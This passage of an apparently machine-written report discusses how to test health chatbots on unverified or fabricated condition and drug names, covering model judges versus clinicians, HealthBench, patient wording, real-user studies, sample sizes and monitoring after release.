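A grader needs no medical training to spot a false acceptance, but the other measures need more judgement. Clinicians should grade urgent advice and check what the replies say about real diseases. Patients, particularly those with rare or contested illnesses, are better placed to grade respect, because other people may not notice wording that these patients find dismissive. Patients rarely seem to be used as graders, however. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health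 Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers, and found that the raters were most often clinicians from a single specialty, usually in panels of five or fewer.

Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so testers often use another language model to judge them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of this practice. Where researchers had compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a good deal between tasks.

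Model judges and clinicians agree more on some questions about a reply than on others. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) compares a panel of three model judges with two clinicians on 95 simulated emergency-care conversations. Kappa was about 0.94 with one clinician and 0.96 with the other on whether a model had given in to the patient. It fell to 0.77 and 0.87 on whether the model had refused appropriately, and the judges approved more of the refusals than either clinician did.

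Kappa varied more widely in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users with signs of psychosis. It was 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" but only 0.34 for "Embellishes". When a disease is fabricated, a judge must decide whether the reply has added to the user's account, which sounds closer to "Embellishes".

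Judging how well a reply handles uncertainty seems especially hard. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Four models replied, and each then judged whether all the replies handled the missing information properly. On a sample of 50 replies, the model judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%.

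Even when all four judges approved a reply, the stricter clinician disagreed about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as too confident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them that way. The sample was small and some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. The clinicians also disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 replies, so a tester can't treat one clinician's opinion as the truth.

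In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), model judges tended to score replies lower than clinicians did. The judges' scores were within one point of the clinicians' 79 to 93% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating, compared with 63 to 93% of the time between clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) sensibly concludes that testers should check a judge against physicians separately for every criterion.

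To check the judge model, two clinicians and two patients could grade the same hundred or so replies about unverified names that it grades. If its grades match theirs on false acceptance but not on respect, it can grade false acceptance while people keep grading respect. The judge should come from a different company than the assistant and should not be given the name of the model that wrote the reply.

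### What HealthBench and its successors score

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation. A model checks which criteria each reply meets. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* lists handling uncertainty and emergencies among HealthBench's seven themes. No theme covers invented names, so a high score does not show that an assistant would reject one.

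Its treatment of uncertainty is still useful. For part of the set, physicians labelled each conversation by whether more information could reduce the uncertainty, whether the uncertainty came from medicine itself, or whether there was none. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, compared these labels with how often physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion:

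| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only the kind that medicine cannot resolve | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could resolve | 28.0% |

An unverified name usually belongs in the last row, because a clinic letter or a search could settle it. Testers should therefore expect disagreement about the ideal reply and write down in advance when asking the user a question counts as good and when it's needless. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better rules won't remove most of the disagreement.

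*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average, and that their weak points included handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Newer models may differ, but the finding is a good reason to send each message several times and look at the worst reply as well as the average.

The successors differ in which users they cover. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as having 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusting scores for length to reduce the benefit of longer answers. The benchmark does not test patients' questions. *ClinConsensus* is a Chinese benchmark with 1,004 cases written for the public and 1,496 for professionals.

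*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of unverified names. It includes nonsensical health questions, misspelt medical terms and a test of whether a model expresses uncertainty, all in 15 languages. One small model, Phi-4mini, expressed uncertainty 91% of the time in languages such as Russian and Bengali, but 25% of the time in languages such as Swahili and Nepali. A developer who tests only in English could miss a drop like this. The prompts told the models to abstain when unsure, so models may express uncertainty less often in ordinary use.

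### Patients' own wording

Benchmark cases often read like a doctor's notes, and models seem to do worse when the same facts are told in another style. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam questions in three ways: in clinical language, as a patient talking about money and work, and as a patient talking about family and tradition and using bodily metaphors. Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

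All 12 open models tested did worse on the versions written in the two patient voices, with the average error rate rising from 36.5% to 46.2%. In the clinical version of one case, the patient had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In another version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations.

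The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the model that wrote them had a higher temperature setting, so Singh and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the voice from those of length and temperature. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, so the drop may be smaller in leading commercial assistants. The patients' words were also a model's imitation of real speech.

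Asking a model to rewrite the message in clinical language before answering halved the gap, but about a third of the rewrites stated an age the patient had not given. Such rewriting could also change an unverified name like "Trexol" to "Trexall" before the assistant answers. A test should therefore check that any rewriting step leaves the name unchanged.

Patients are a better source of wording for test messages than a script. A tester can show people a short description of an illness and ask them to write to the assistant as they normally would, or can use past messages if the users have agreed. Both kinds of message contain the misspellings, half-remembered names and missing details that scripted messages lack.

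### Testing with real users

A good reply to a complete message does not guarantee that a person will get the help they need. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the study mentioned earlier, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

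| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Models playing the part of users | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used their own sources, mostly search engines and trusted health sites, did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing care.

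Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one reply correctly sent the user to emergency care and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

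Simulated users missed most of these problems. Their results also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. The chatbots date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a developer would have to test that with real people.

A similar study could test how the assistant responds to unverified names. Participants would get a scenario and a clinic letter naming either a real rare condition or an invented one, then talk to one of two versions of the assistant. Afterwards, researchers would ask what the participants would do next, whether they thought the condition existed and whether they had felt taken seriously. The first answer matters most, because urgent advice in the transcript has failed if the user overlooks it. At the end, the researchers must tell participants which conditions were invented.

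### How many names are enough

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent items is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An assistant with a true failure rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 items without a failure, and one with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300. When a test of *n* items finds no failures, testers usually report the failure rate at which the chance of that result falls to 5%, which is about 3 ÷ *n*.

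| Items tested | Highest plausible rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These limits apply to each group separately. Sixty error-free replies about fabricated names don't measure the rate of false denial. Even if the assistant denies none of 300 real names, its false denial rate could still be 1%, or ten in every thousand people who mention a real but unfamiliar name.

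Repeating the same names doesn't add as much information as finding new ones. In the orthodontic audit, the five models tended to make clinically consequential errors on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83. If repeated replies to one name were equally alike, five replies to each of 60 names would be worth

300 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.83) ≈ 69

independent items, not 300. This is only a rough guide, because the audit measured likeness between models and not between repeated runs of one model.

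There are enough rare diseases and fabricated names for groups of 300, but not enough new and contested names. The FDA approves only a few dozen novel drugs a year, so that group might have fewer than 100 names, even with foreign drugs and newly described diseases. For small groups, the tester should report the uncertainty with the score and have people read every reply.

### What to monitor after release

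Complaints are a biased measure of how well the assistant handles unfamiliar names. Users may well object when told that their real illness does not exist, but they have no reason to object to a fluent description of a fabricated one. A developer who responded only to complaints would gradually push the assistant towards accepting every name. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of conversations in which a user mentioned a name the assistant did not recognise, with the users' consent and identifying details removed.

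Several signals can show reviewers where to look first:

- The user later supplies a letter, a gene or an official page that confirms a name the assistant had doubted.
- The assistant describes a name even though its search found nothing.
- The share of replies that question common diagnoses rises.
- An unfamiliar name suddenly appears in many conversations, which may mean a new drug, a renamed disease or a hoax.
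- Users leave straight after the assistant says it doesn't know the name, more often in one language than in others.

The last signal is ambiguous because a user who leaves may have gone to call the clinic, as the assistant suggested. A short follow-up question to users who agree to it would help show why they left.

New names need a separate, regular test. Each week, the developer can ask the assistant about the latest approved drugs and newly named diseases. If the assistant says one doesn't exist, the developer can correct the search tool or the instructions without waiting for the next model.

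The developer should repeat the full test, with fresh fabricated names, whenever the model, its instructions or its search tool changes. When reviewers find an error in a real conversation, the developer should add it to the test set, along with several new names of the same kind, so that a later version can't pass just by learning the original name.
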